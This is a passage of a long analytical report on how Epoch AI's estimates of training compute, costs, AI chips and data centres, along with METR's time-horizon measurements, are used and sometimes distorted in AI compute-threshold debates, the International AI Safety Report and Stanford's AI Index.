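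OpenAI knows how much compute it used to train GPT-4 and has the duty to notify, so applying the Act to GPT-4 doesn't require Epoch AI's estimate. Outside estimates are useful to legislators choosing a threshold, to a regulator that suspects a provider has failed to report, and to anyone trying to work out what the law covers. Heim and Koessler found one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, that its developer had officially reported as above 10^25. They relied on Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5, and thought there might be a handful of other models above the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released that same month, also exceeded it.

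### Heim and Koessler's case for a first filter

Researchers were already arguing for regulating AI through computing power when the AI Act passed. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) described compute as a good means of governing the most compute-intensive models, but warned that better hardware and software would gradually make it less effective. Heim and Koessler, both then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, focused on thresholds.

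More training compute lowers a model's loss, its error in predicting data. Lower loss tends to bring greater capabilities, and more capable models can do more harm if people misuse them or if they fail. These relationships are all imprecise, so Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They defend using it because it has practical advantages that better measures of risk lack.

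Compute is known before training and easy to calculate, and a cloud company can check the total without seeing the model or its data. A compute threshold is also hard to evade, because a developer who uses less compute with the same algorithms gets a weaker model.

Training cost rises with compute, so most small companies and universities stay below the thresholds. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^26 FLOP training run costs about $70 million and a 10^25 FLOP run about $7 million. They assume a rental price of $1.80 per H100 hour, which they call rather optimistic. At the same rental price, a 10^26 FLOP run would cost about $126 million if the H100s ran at 16-bit speed and 40% utilisation, as they did for Llama 3.1.

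Heim and Koessler therefore conclude that regulators should use compute to select models for closer scrutiny, and evaluations to determine which safeguards a developer ultimately needs. Other regulators work in a similar way. The US Environmental Protection Agency carries out a full risk assessment only if the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks they create. Heim and Koessler thought that the American order fitted this approach and that the AI Act mostly did, especially since providers can contest the presumption.

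### Hooker's objections

Hooker published her essay on 8 July 2024 and revised it on 30 July. She doubts that the relationship between compute and risk is stable enough to support any fixed threshold. Better data, fine-tuning and new designs let developers get more from the same compute, and a new architecture could change the relationship altogether.

Her main evidence comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. In two years, the best daily scores of models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 38.59% to 77.15%. She also cites examples such as Aya 23 8B, which easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. This is good evidence that parameter count has become a poor guide to performance, but training compute also depends on the amount of training data. A model with a tenth of the parameters and ten times the data needs the same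 number of operations to train. She would have had to compare the models' training compute to show that compute had also become a poor guide.

Her point about prediction is harder to answer. Scaling laws predict loss from compute, and many are based on fewer than 100 models. Specific abilities can appear irregularly as models grow. If we can't predict how much compute it takes for a dangerous ability to appear, we can't show that 10^25 is a better threshold than 10^24 or 10^26.

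She also objects that legislators defined compute badly, without explaining how to count it for mixture-of-experts models, systems made of several models, or a model that one company trains and another continues to train. Mixture-of-experts models are easier to handle than they seem, because a count of the operations actually carried out already includes all the experts. A chain of models that are each below the threshold but powerful together is harder to deal with.

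Hooker's clearest example of a badly set threshold is the order's threshold for biological models. The protein model xTrimoPGLM already exceeded it about sixfold, and Hooker saw no sign that such models were decidedly riskier than earlier ones. A developer could also avoid it by keeping biological data below half of the training data. Heim and Koessler also had doubts about the threshold, noting that specialised biological tools need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so many more developers could reach a threshold. They added that there was little research on how the tools' capabilities grow with compute.

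### How each side answers the other

Heim and Koessler accept that Hooker identifies relevant problems, but argue that she overlooks what thresholds are for and describes the existing rules inaccurately. In their view, a threshold can be a crude filter as long as exceeding it leads mainly to notification and testing. They also expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust.

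Taking a closer look at models above the threshold does more to answer the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models than the complaint that they miss dangerous ones. A dangerous model below the threshold doesn't get the closer look that would reveal the danger. The AI Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission classify such a model despite its lower compute, but someone has to notice the model first. The US order included no comparable option alongside its provisional thresholds.

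Both sides cite a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues, which found that improvements made after the main training run can be worth a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, but they draw opposite conclusions from it. Hooker concludes that training compute leaves out much of what makes a model risky. Heim and Koessler respond that a regulator could set the threshold about ten times lower as a safety margin, and that such improvements are unlikely to let a model overtake others trained with orders of magnitude more compute. Their response depends on the gains from later techniques staying in roughly the same range. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argued that they might not, because developers can also raise a model's capabilities by using far more compute when it answers questions.

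Cohere, which trains language models itself, summarised Hooker's essay for policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds*. Another critic argued in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that thresholds give developers another reason to train with less compute. Heim and Koessler regard efficiency gains as normal progress rather than evasion. The two views are compatible, since developers already want to use less compute to save money, and a threshold strengthens that incentive mainly for models that would otherwise end up just above it.

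Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* gave the most practical reply to the critics, after California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had questioned compute thresholds. Without some filter, the article argues, developers would have to run expensive safety tests on every new model, which would hurt start-ups most. To account for new training methods, it suggests counting other kinds of compute or covering any model with capabilities similar to those of models above the threshold. The second option would catch more of the models Hooker worries about, but developers would no longer know before training whether the rule applied.

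Hooker proposes replacing the fixed compute threshold with one that changes over time and uses an index combining compute with other measures, including tests for the particular risks that worry governments. She compares this to the EU's poverty line, which is 60% of median income and so rises with wages. Regulators would examine only the top 5–10% of models each year. Heim and Koessler also want regulators to update thresholds and combine them with other measures, but they would keep a simple, early test for the first stage. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) still found a "clear lack of consensus" on the subject.

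### What both sides take from Epoch AI

Both sides use Epoch AI's data to describe which models a threshold covers. Hooker cites Epoch AI to support her statement that the AI Act would affect only a handful of models when it took effect. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* later projected that this number would grow every year under any fixed threshold. Hooker uses the database to show that language models need far more compute than most models for vision or biology. She also plots the notable models to show that a few very large ones skew the distribution, as part of her case against a fixed threshold. Her figures for biological models come from a 2024 Epoch AI analysis.

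Heim and Koessler rely on Epoch AI more heavily. They use its data to chart models against the two thresholds and to support their statement that training compute grows about fourfold a year. They recommend that regulators measure compute by counting operations, following a guide by Sevilla and others. They would leave fine-tuning out of the total, partly because, according to Epoch AI's data, it usually adds only about 1% to pre-training compute and at most 14% in the large cases they knew of.

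The central disagreement doesn't depend on Epoch AI's database. Hooker bases her claim that compute is an unstable guide to risk on leaderboard scores and research into scaling laws. Heim and Koessler base their claim that it is a good filter on scaling laws too, and on when and how cheaply a regulator can obtain a model's compute figure. If Epoch AI's estimates were wrong, both sides would have to revise their counts of affected models but could keep their positions. Hooker thanked Heim and Sevilla for comments on her essay.

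Her own proposal would make the choice of data more important. A regulator can apply a fixed threshold to one model at a time, but can't identify the top 5% without deciding which models to count. In Epoch AI's database as of November 2026, the top 5% would be about 187 models if all models were counted, or about 56 if only notable ones were.

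## 2023 to 2026: the figures spread through international reports and think-tank work

Reports that summarise AI research for governments reuse Epoch AI's figures, so officials can rely on the data without consulting the database themselves. The most prominent is the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. World leaders asked for it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

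### The International AI Safety Report

The interim edition of Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* came out in May 2024, with contributions from 75 experts. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's founders, was in its writing group. The report has sections on recent trends in compute, data and algorithms, and on whether these resources will keep growing rapidly. These are Epoch AI's main subjects, but the contributor list doesn't show who wrote which section.

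The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated its advisory panel, so a figure in the report carries more official weight than the same figure on a small nonprofit's website.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has closer links to Epoch AI than the earlier editions. Its writing group included Anson Ho, another of Epoch AI's founders, and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, whom Epoch AI named as a member of its board in January 2026. Jaime Sevilla was an informal reviewer. Their involvement makes it less likely that the other writers misread the data, but it also means that some of the people best placed to question the figures had helped produce them.

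Epoch AI or its researchers produced 20 of the 89 sources that first appear in the section on AI capabilities by 2030. Epoch AI published 17 of them, and the other three are research papers. Two of the papers are the 2022 and 2024 versions of one study on whether developers will run out of human-written training text, so the 20 sources amount to 19 separate works. The background chapter also credits Epoch AI for three charts, which show benchmark scores, training compute since 2012 and the revenue of AI companies.

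| Claim in the 2026 edition | Epoch AI work cited | What happened to the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown "about 5x per year" | Trends dashboard, and a study whose title gives "4–5x" | "About" remains, but no range |
| The largest training runs "have now likely exceeded" 10^26 FLOP | AI models database | "Likely" remains, but no range |
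| Training methods become two to six times more efficient each year | 2024 paper on algorithmic progress | Full range given |
| Training datasets grow 2.5-fold a year on average | 2022 paper on the supply of text | Average only |
| One company may own 10–40% of the world's data-centre AI chips | 2024 study of limits to scaling | Full range given |
| Research and development takes up most of AI companies' compute spending | Analysis of OpenAI's spending in 2024 | One company's figure applied to the industry |

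The last of these claims changed the most between source and citation. *Most of OpenAI's 2024 Compute Went to Experiments*, by Epoch AI, describes one company in one year, but Bengio and colleagues cite it for a statement about AI companies in general. The analysis can't show that other developers divide their compute similarly, though they may well do so.

The writers hedged their figures for the growth of training compute and the 10^26 FLOP mark, but left out the ranges behind them. A missing range matters most where they project a growth rate several years ahead. They write that if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, developers could train the most compute-intensive models of 2030 with roughly 3,000 times more compute than today. This is consistent with five years of fivefold growth, which gives a factor of 3,125. But Epoch AI's range for frontier language models is four- to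 sixfold a year, which over five years gives a factor of about 1,000 to 7,800.

The same section also gives a second figure in its list of key points, where compute could grow 125-fold by 2030, the result of three years of fivefold growth. From a starting point of 10^26 FLOP, 125-fold growth leads to about 10^28 FLOP and 3,000-fold growth to about 3 × 10^29. If an official used the section to choose a threshold for 2030, their choice could therefore differ by a factor of 24 depending on which page they had read.

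The treatment of algorithmic efficiency has a similar problem, even though the writers give Epoch AI's full range. They put the best estimate at about threefold a year and explain that the underlying study can't rule out anything between twofold and sixfold. They then write that progress at the upper end of the range could let developers reach the same capabilities by 2030 with 10 to 100 times less compute. But sixfold gains each year for four years would cut the compute needed about 1,300-fold. The 10 to 100 range fits gains of two- to threefold a year, which give reductions of 16- to 81-fold.

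The edition makes no specific policy recommendations, but in this passage the writers advise regulators to consider rules that can adapt to rapid change. The corrected number makes this advice more urgent. With a hundredfold reduction, a developer in 2030 would need only 10^23 FLOP to match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP today. With a 1,300-fold reduction, less than 10^22 would be enough.

Bengio and colleagues also include four scenarios for 2030 that the OECD developed. In most respects these are a separate judgement by an intergovernmental body, but the version in the safety report cites Epoch AI on whether compute can keep growing. In one scenario, rapid progress continues because compute and data meet no substantial limits before 2030, and in another, progress slows because of bottlenecks in hardware, energy and data. Both cite the same 2024 Epoch AI study of whether scaling can continue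 until 2030. This is a fair use of the study, which examined the possible bottlenecks and found that they probably wouldn't stop growth, but the scenarios don't independently confirm that finding.

### Stanford's AI Index

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* relies on the data even more. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, or HAI, publishes this statistical survey of the field every year. At least 20 charts in the 2026 edition's chapter on research and development come from Epoch AI:

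- seven count notable models by country, sector or organisation;
- two show how openly developers release their models and training code;
- five show the models' parameters, training data, training time and training compute;
- six cover chips, global computing capacity and power.

The chapter's counts of notable models and its charts of their training compute all come from Epoch AI, but its figures for the energy individual models use to answer queries come from Jegham and colleagues. In the chapter's headline comparison, American organisations produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese organisations produced 30. These totals include only the models that Epoch AI's staff had found and judged notable.

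Stanford HAI explains that Epoch AI selects the models by hand, so the dataset isn't a census and trends should be read as patterns within it. It dates its copy of the data to 12 February 2026 and warns that yearly totals may differ from those in the report's previous edition because Epoch AI keeps adding old and new models. A model whose authors work in several countries can count once for each country. A footnote describes Epoch AI's three ways of estimating training compute.

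The chapter's main findings sometimes omit these warnings. The overview states that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, and the chart of models by type of access shows the total falling from 98 to 95. But Stanford HAI copied the data only six weeks after the end of 2025, and Epoch AI can take months to add less prominent models. Adding three more models for 2025 would erase the decline. The decline may be real, but the data was copied too early to establish it.

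Stanford HAI treats its comparison of American and Chinese training compute more carefully. Its chart shows American models using more, but it notes in the text that the recent comparison "cannot be fully substantiated" because American developers haven't reported their figures. It still leaves out Epoch AI's confidence labels, so readers can't tell that the estimate for GPT-4, one of the models named in the chart, is "Speculative" and less certain than the rest.

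The chapter also has calculations that seem to build on the database. Stanford HAI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 caused emissions equal to 72,816 tons of carbon dioxide, and repeats this number among its highlights. It credits the chart to the AI Index, but says that its analysis of energy and the environment draws on Epoch AI's data about individual models. Estimating emissions requires the type of chip, the training time and the source of the electricity. If the result were accurate to within a factor of three, the true value could lie anywhere between about 24,000 and 218,000 tons, a far wider range than five significant figures suggest.

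### One estimate behind several reports

Repetition can look like agreement, as with the claim that the largest training runs have passed 10^26 FLOP. President Biden's order used 10^26 FLOP as its general threshold, so a lawyer or official could easily have reason to quote the claim.

Bengio and colleagues plot Epoch AI's estimates for individual models and write in the caption, crediting Epoch AI, that the largest runs have likely exceeded 10^26 FLOP. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary on a legal blog, repeats the figure in a sentence that begins "According to the Report". That sentence keeps the word "likely" but does not name Epoch AI. It also says that the runs passed the mark in 2025, while the original caption says only that they have passed it by now.

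The AI Index, a university's statistical yearbook, charts training compute using Epoch AI's database. A legal blog and an international scientific report use figures from the same database, so agreement among the three does not independently confirm the claim. If Epoch AI had overestimated the compute used to train the largest models, all three would be wrong.

This mistake is easier to make because Bengio and colleagues cite Epoch AI's benchmark data and the 2025 AI Index as two examples of existing reviews of AI capabilities. The two overlap, since the Index takes its data on models from Epoch AI. Nestor Maslej, the first author of the 2025 Index, was also one of the four core writers of the 2026 safety report.

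The estimate may still be right. For the largest models, it is also easier to show that training compute exceeded 10^26 FLOP than to give an exact figure, because the conclusion holds despite a fairly large error if the true value is well above that threshold. Confirming it would take evidence from outside the database, such as a developer's own statement of its training compute or a notification to a regulator. A second research group could also make its own estimate, but it would have to start from much the same public information.

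Reports that share Epoch AI's data can also seem to disagree about how fast AI is growing if a reader compares only their summaries. In the overview of its chapter, Stanford HAI writes that the computing power behind notable models has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, a figure that refers to the total capacity of AI chips worldwide. Bengio and colleagues give a rate of about five times a year, which refers to the compute used in the largest individual training runs. Both figures come from Epoch AI, and both can be right because developers can devote a growing share of the world's chips to one run or keep the run going for longer.

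### Use by think tanks

The clearest think-tank case is Heim and Koessler's recommendation, made while they were at the Centre for the Governance of AI, to leave fine-tuning out of a model's total compute. The recommendation rests partly on Epoch AI's finding that fine-tuning usually adds about 1%. If fine-tuning came to use half as much compute as pre-training, a developer could exceed a compute threshold by a wide margin and still report a total below it.

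That figure may be out of date. According to Bengio and colleagues, by February 2026 improvements in AI increasingly came from techniques applied after a model's initial training. Training models to reason step by step also takes extra compute. The 2026 edition gives no figure for the extra compute, and it still describes the later stage as only moderately compute-intensive. But a regulator who adopted the recommendation today would need a new measurement first.

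The KIRA Center's report on German compute strategy used Epoch AI's data to calculate how Germany's capacity compares with that of other countries. If the data included a larger share of American clusters than of German ones, Germany would seem further behind than it is.

The evidence is weaker for the Institute for Progress and the Center for a New American Security, two Washington think tanks, because it consists of testimonials in Epoch AI's impact report for 2025. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress says that Epoch AI is probably the organisation he cites most. Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security says that its work on reasoning models helped him describe trends accurately in his policy reports. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI also counts it among the organisations he cites most. None of them names a document, a figure or a recommendation.

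Epoch AI surveyed people it believed benefited from its work and published only some of their answers, so the testimonials can't show how common satisfied users are. A think-tank analyst who had found the data unreliable would be unlikely to appear among them. The testimonials are still believable as evidence of regular citation, since the people who gave them have little reason to lie about what they read.

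Four of the ten respondents also worked on or reviewed the 2026 international safety report, a connection their job titles don't show. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center was a core writer, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was in the writing group, and Anderljung and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project were informal reviewers. Bommasani says his colleagues at the AI Index use Epoch AI's material extensively, which the 20 charts confirm. Lifland gives the most specific example of a calculation. His group estimated the recent rate of software progress for a forecasting model using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number.

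Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI says one reason for the wide use is that all camps in Washington's federal policy circles trust Epoch AI and don't suspect it of motivated reasoning. This is one person's impression, but it fits the threshold debate, in which Hooker and her opponents used the same database. When both sides trust a source, they can argue about policy without first arguing about the numbers, but they also have little reason to check them.

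### METR's time horizons

Governments also depend on other small groups. METR, a research nonprofit, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, and its results appear beside Epoch AI's in the 2026 safety report. METR gives each model a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, and compares its success on each with the time a skilled person needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time.

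METR calculates this by fitting a curve to each model's results:

Probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds half the time), and β determines how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR can use the same curve to find the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). This 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and a sixteenth if β is 0.5.

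*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) explains a mistake that remained in METR's calculation until 3 March 2026. The fitting procedure penalised steep curves, so every curve came out slightly too shallow. Strong models succeed at most of the tasks in the set, and a curve that falls too slowly from their high success rates reaches 50% at too long a task length. Fixing the mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older ones less. The 80% horizons had generally been too low.

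Bengio and colleagues used both the 50% and 80% time horizons before the correction. In the technical part of the 2026 edition, they write that the longest tasks AI systems could complete half the time had grown to 2.5 hours in 2025. A 20% cut, the largest METR found, would reduce this to two hours. But the edition mainly uses the 80% horizon, of about half an hour. The mistake would have made that figure too low, so the correction would raise it.

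The edition appeared in February 2026 and covers evidence published before December 2025, so it could not have included the new values. It is unclear whether its publishers, or those of other reports that had cited METR, have since changed the figures. A finished report keeps the old number until someone corrects it, and a fall of at most 20% may not seem worth correcting.

By 20 March 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, nearly five times the figure in a report published the month before. Part of the increase may come from a change in the tasks, since METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes expanding the set from 170 tasks to 228 in January. Even so, for an official who wanted to know what AI agents could do in March, the age of the report's figure would have been a much bigger problem than the mistake in it.

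Other sources of uncertainty in METR's measurements are also larger than the mistake. The choice of tasks alone can often change a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. For Opus 4.6, leaving out the public tasks lowers the 50% horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others. It calculates that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), by one of the measurements' main authors, says that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

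Bengio and colleagues repeat some of these doubts in the body of the 2026 safety report, where they explain that METR's tasks are tidier than real software work and that an 80% success rate is probably too low for many professional uses. But the list of key developments near the front omits some of this caution, and says that AI agents can now "reliably complete" some tasks of about half an hour. That claim is based on the 80% horizon, at which agents fail one time in five.

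Anyone can redo Epoch AI's estimates from its published notes if the model's developer has disclosed enough information. Other researchers can examine METR's statistical method but can't repeat most of its tests, because only 34 of its 228 tasks have public versions. METR keeps the rest private to stop developers from training on them.

METR's correction is easier to follow than a change in Epoch AI's database, whose changelog leaves out the figures for individual models. METR gave the date, explained the mistake and listed the old and new values for all its models, so anyone who quoted a METR figure before March 2026 can look up how much it has changed.

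## 2024 to 2026: databases of costs, chips and data centres

Between 2024 and 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of how much money a developer needs, how much hardware a country has and how much electricity that hardware draws. Officials can't work these out from training compute alone. The estimates depend on prices, company accounts and satellite images, and they can change severalfold with the definition of "cost" or "computing power".

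### Several prices for GPT-4

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the cost of training 41 models, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. The researchers worked at Epoch AI and Stanford, and Stanford's AI Index supported the study with a grant. They used 142 hardware prices from 2015 to 2023, 52 for purchase and 90 for rental.

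Their preferred method spreads the purchase price over the hardware's life, which accountants call amortisation. A developer can use its chips again after a training run, so the method charges the run only for the value the chips lose while it lasts. Chips lose value mainly because newer ones offer more performance for the money. The formula is approximately:

Hardware cost of a run ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

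Cottier and colleagues assume that hardware is losing value at a yearly rate of 0.32 when a training run begins, and divide this by the 8,760 hours in a year to get an hourly rate. They include a share of the servers and the network in the value of each chip, which makes it roughly twice the price of the bare chip. If a developer spends $100 million on hardware and starts a 90-day run a year later, the hardware is worth about $72 million at the start, and the run uses up about $5.8 million of that value. They then add the cost of electricity.

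By this method, GPT-4 cost $40 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra $30 million. On average across the models, chips made up 44% of the cost, the rest of the servers 29%, the network between them 17% and energy 9%.

The second, simpler method multiplies the number of chip-hours by the hourly price a cloud company charged. The AI Index published such estimates in 2024, also in collaboration with Epoch AI. They are about twice as high on average as those from the first method, which would put GPT-4 at around $80 million.

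The two methods give different estimates because a rental price also covers the cloud company's buildings, staff and profit. Developers that own their chips, or have a private deal with a cloud company, don't pay the public price, so Cottier and colleagues expect the rental method to overestimate costs for the largest models. But their own method leaves out the cost of data-centre buildings.

| Question | What the estimate covers | GPT-4 |
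|---|---|---|
| How much value did the final training run use up? | Amortised hardware and energy | $40 million |
| What would the final run have cost at public rental prices? | Cloud price per chip-hour | About $80 million, at the average ratio |
| How much hardware value did the whole project use up? | The final run plus experiments and failed attempts | $90 million |
| What did the hardware cost to buy? | Chips, servers and network | $800 million |

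The $800 million is the most useful figure for judging whether a new company could enter the market, because a company that wants its own hardware has to raise the money before it can train anything. The choice of method could also decide whether a rule based on training cost applies to a model. A threshold of $50 million would exclude GPT-4 by the first method but include it by the second.

The growth rate depends less on the method. Amortised costs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9), and rental costs grew 2.5-fold. If one method gives about twice the cost of the other for both early and late models, the growth rate is the same. But excluding models trained on Google's own chips raises the rate to about threefold.

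Google doesn't sell those chips, called TPUs, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate their cost. They calculated a manufacturing cost of $2,203 for the TPU v4 and a sale price of $12,119 based on the price of comparable chips, then used a value in between. The estimate for Gemini Ultra, which Google trained on TPUs, is therefore less certain than the one for GPT-4.

Staff costs are even harder to estimate. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the cost of researchers and engineers, including their equity, made up 29–49% of total development costs for four models. They started from the list of contributors in each model's paper, which had 284 names for GPT-4, and assumed that a typical contributor spent a fifth of their working time on the model, with a range of 5% to 80%. Few companies have published anything that would narrow that range.

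At 2.4-fold growth a year, the most expensive publicly announced training run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. The interval around that growth rate gives a range of about $560 million to $2.3 billion. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said in April 2024 that developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year. Epoch AI now puts the growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year, above the top of the 2024 interval. If costs had grown that fast since GPT-4, the projected cost for the start of 2027 would be nearly $5 billion.

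### Clusters and national shares

Governments also want to know how much AI hardware they have compared with other countries. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues built the database that Epoch AI later renamed GPU Clusters. They counted a set of AI chips on one campus as an AI supercomputer if its computing speed was at least 1% of the leading system's at the time. They found most of these systems through company announcements, the Top500 list of supercomputers and Epoch AI's notable models.

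The speed of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and early 2025, as the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew about 1.6-fold a year. Power needs doubled every year, and hardware costs grew almost as fast. The leading system in March 2025 was Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, with 200,000 chips, an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion and a power requirement of about 300 megawatts.

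If these trends continue, the leading system in June 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power, the output of nine nuclear reactors. Pilz and colleagues call their projection method simplistic and expect power to be the main obstacle.

Pilz and colleagues' most quoted result is that the United States had about 75% of the computing speed in the dataset in March 2025 and China about 15%. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, but this doesn't distort national shares if coverage is equally low everywhere, and they think it roughly is. They estimate that the dataset also covers 10–20% of China's capacity, based on a comparison with a national total from the market researcher IDC.

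But that range leaves room for a large error. If the dataset held 20% of American capacity and 10% of Chinese capacity, China's true share would be about 25%, compared with about 8% if the percentages were reversed. The United States would lead in either case.

Coverage of individual companies and chips varies much more, which could bias the comparison towards either the United States or China. The dataset includes 43% of Meta's capacity, 10% of Amazon's cloud capacity and nothing from Apple. It understates American capacity by including less than 4% of Google's TPUs, and Chinese capacity by including about 2% of the chips Nvidia designed for sale in China. China's share in the data rose from about 20% at the start of 2019 to about 40% at the start of 2022 and then fell, and Pilz and colleagues aren't sure whether the rise was real.

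The comparison between the United States and China also depends on the unit. The national shares are based on 16-bit speed, which gives the United States 4.8 times as much capacity as China. The ratio is 7.7 in H100-equivalents, which use 8-bit speed where the chips offer it. Older chips without an 8-bit mode count for less in that unit, and the Chinese systems in the dataset may include more of them. The paper's text gives the ratio as "almost 9 times", which matches neither set of totals.

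Epoch AI has since checked the shares against customs records and data on domestic production. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, by this method, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The American share is close to that in the cluster data and the Chinese share is a third lower, though the two sets of figures cover different periods and count different things.

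The data are much weaker for smaller countries. The European Union's total was about 50,000 H100-equivalents, so finding one missing cluster of 10,000 H100s would raise it by a fifth, compared with about 1% for the American total. A missing cluster could distort the KIRA Center's comparison of Germany with other countries even more, since Germany is only one part of the European total. The dataset also covers government systems better than company ones. If German capacity is more concentrated in public research centres than American capacity is, the comparison makes Germany look stronger than it is.

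The US Federal Reserve cited Epoch AI in a 2025 note on AI competition and used the cluster data in another note in February 2026. The Federal Reserve (2026) combined the data with its staff's calculations to chart national capacity up to July 2025 and planned clusters up to 2030. It warned readers to treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage was limited and China discloses little. It left China out of the chart of planned clusters.

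That was careful, but the American figures are also lower bounds. A reader who applies the warning only to China would conclude that the true gap is smaller than the chart shows. Because both sides may be undercounted, the gap could also be the same or larger.

Financial publications give the shares with less explanation. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter for investors, gives the United States 75%, China 15% and the EU less than 5%, and labels the data "2025-26 estimates". MUFG credits both Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, but the Federal Reserve also takes its cluster data from Epoch AI, so the figures may well come from a single source.

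### Working back from revenue to chips

Counting chips sold avoids the problem of unreported clusters, because a chip appears in its maker's revenue even if the buyer never discloses it. For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts with quarterly revenue from AI computing products, which totalled $102.3 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2025. It removes the few per cent that come from software and cloud services, splits the rest among chip types using Nvidia's comments to investors, and divides each amount by an average price to estimate the number sold.

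Prices are a large source of error because Nvidia rarely publishes them. Epoch AI collects them from press reports and analysts, and it is not always clear whether a price is for a bare chip or a share of a complete server. For the H100 and its successor, the H200, Epoch AI assumed an average price of $25,000 to $32,000 in 2024. The lower price implies 28% more chips than the higher one.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later gave shipment figures that Epoch AI's estimates could be checked against. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped four million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and three million of the newer Blackwell generation, both excluding China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips.

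For estimates based on revenue and press reports, these are good results. But the Hopper comparison is a weaker test than it seems, because Epoch AI had adjusted its price ranges for 2024 and 2025 partly in response to Huang's figures. A Blackwell B200 counts for about 2.5 H100s, so in H100-equivalents the undercount of 460,000 Blackwell chips outweighs the overcount of 300,000 Hoppers. If Huang's round numbers are exact, the model underestimated the total by roughly 850,000 H100-equivalents.

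The evidence for other companies is thinner:

- **Google:** Epoch AI infers spending on TPUs from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and estimates the price from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin.
- **Amazon:** it relies mainly on one disclosure of sales volume, along with analysts' estimates and what is known about large data centres. Epoch AI has the least confidence in these figures.
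- **Huawei:** it combines other analysts' estimates of the number of chips.
- **Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer:** it uses revenue and unit figures from the company's annual report.

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. These chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City. Servers, cooling and other equipment roughly double a data centre's power needs, so the total draw would be around 20 gigawatts.

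The total covers chips delivered since 2022, some of which may still have been waiting for a building or a power connection. It includes chips that owners have since retired, though Epoch AI expects the effect to be small because most of the stock is recent. Sales figures also don't show where the chips are.

### Estimating a data centre's power

The data-centre database starts from individual sites, using satellite images and permits. Images taken months apart show which buildings are finished. They also show cooling equipment, which helps indicate how much power a site can use, because nearly all of that power turns into heat that the equipment has to remove. Permits can list the capacity of generators, since operators often need permission to build or run them.

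Power is easier to estimate from above than computing capacity, because a building looks much the same whatever chips are inside. Colossus needed about 1,500 watts per chip, roughly twice the H100's own rating of 700 watts. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known site in November 2026, has an estimated capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI describes the largest sites as approaching a gigawatt, which for Colossus 2 is less than 700 watts per H100-equivalent. An analyst who correctly estimated the power of such a site but assumed it was full of H100s would estimate less than half its computing capacity.

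Such site estimates also show how quickly the older cluster data became outdated. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had a capacity of about 105,000 H100-equivalents, 7% of that of Colossus 2. The 2025 cluster dataset listed 110,000 for all of China.

Electricity planners mostly need the power figures. The International Energy Agency cited Epoch AI in its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, but the citation alone doesn't show how much the agency's forecasts rely on Epoch's estimates.

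### When the unit decides the answer

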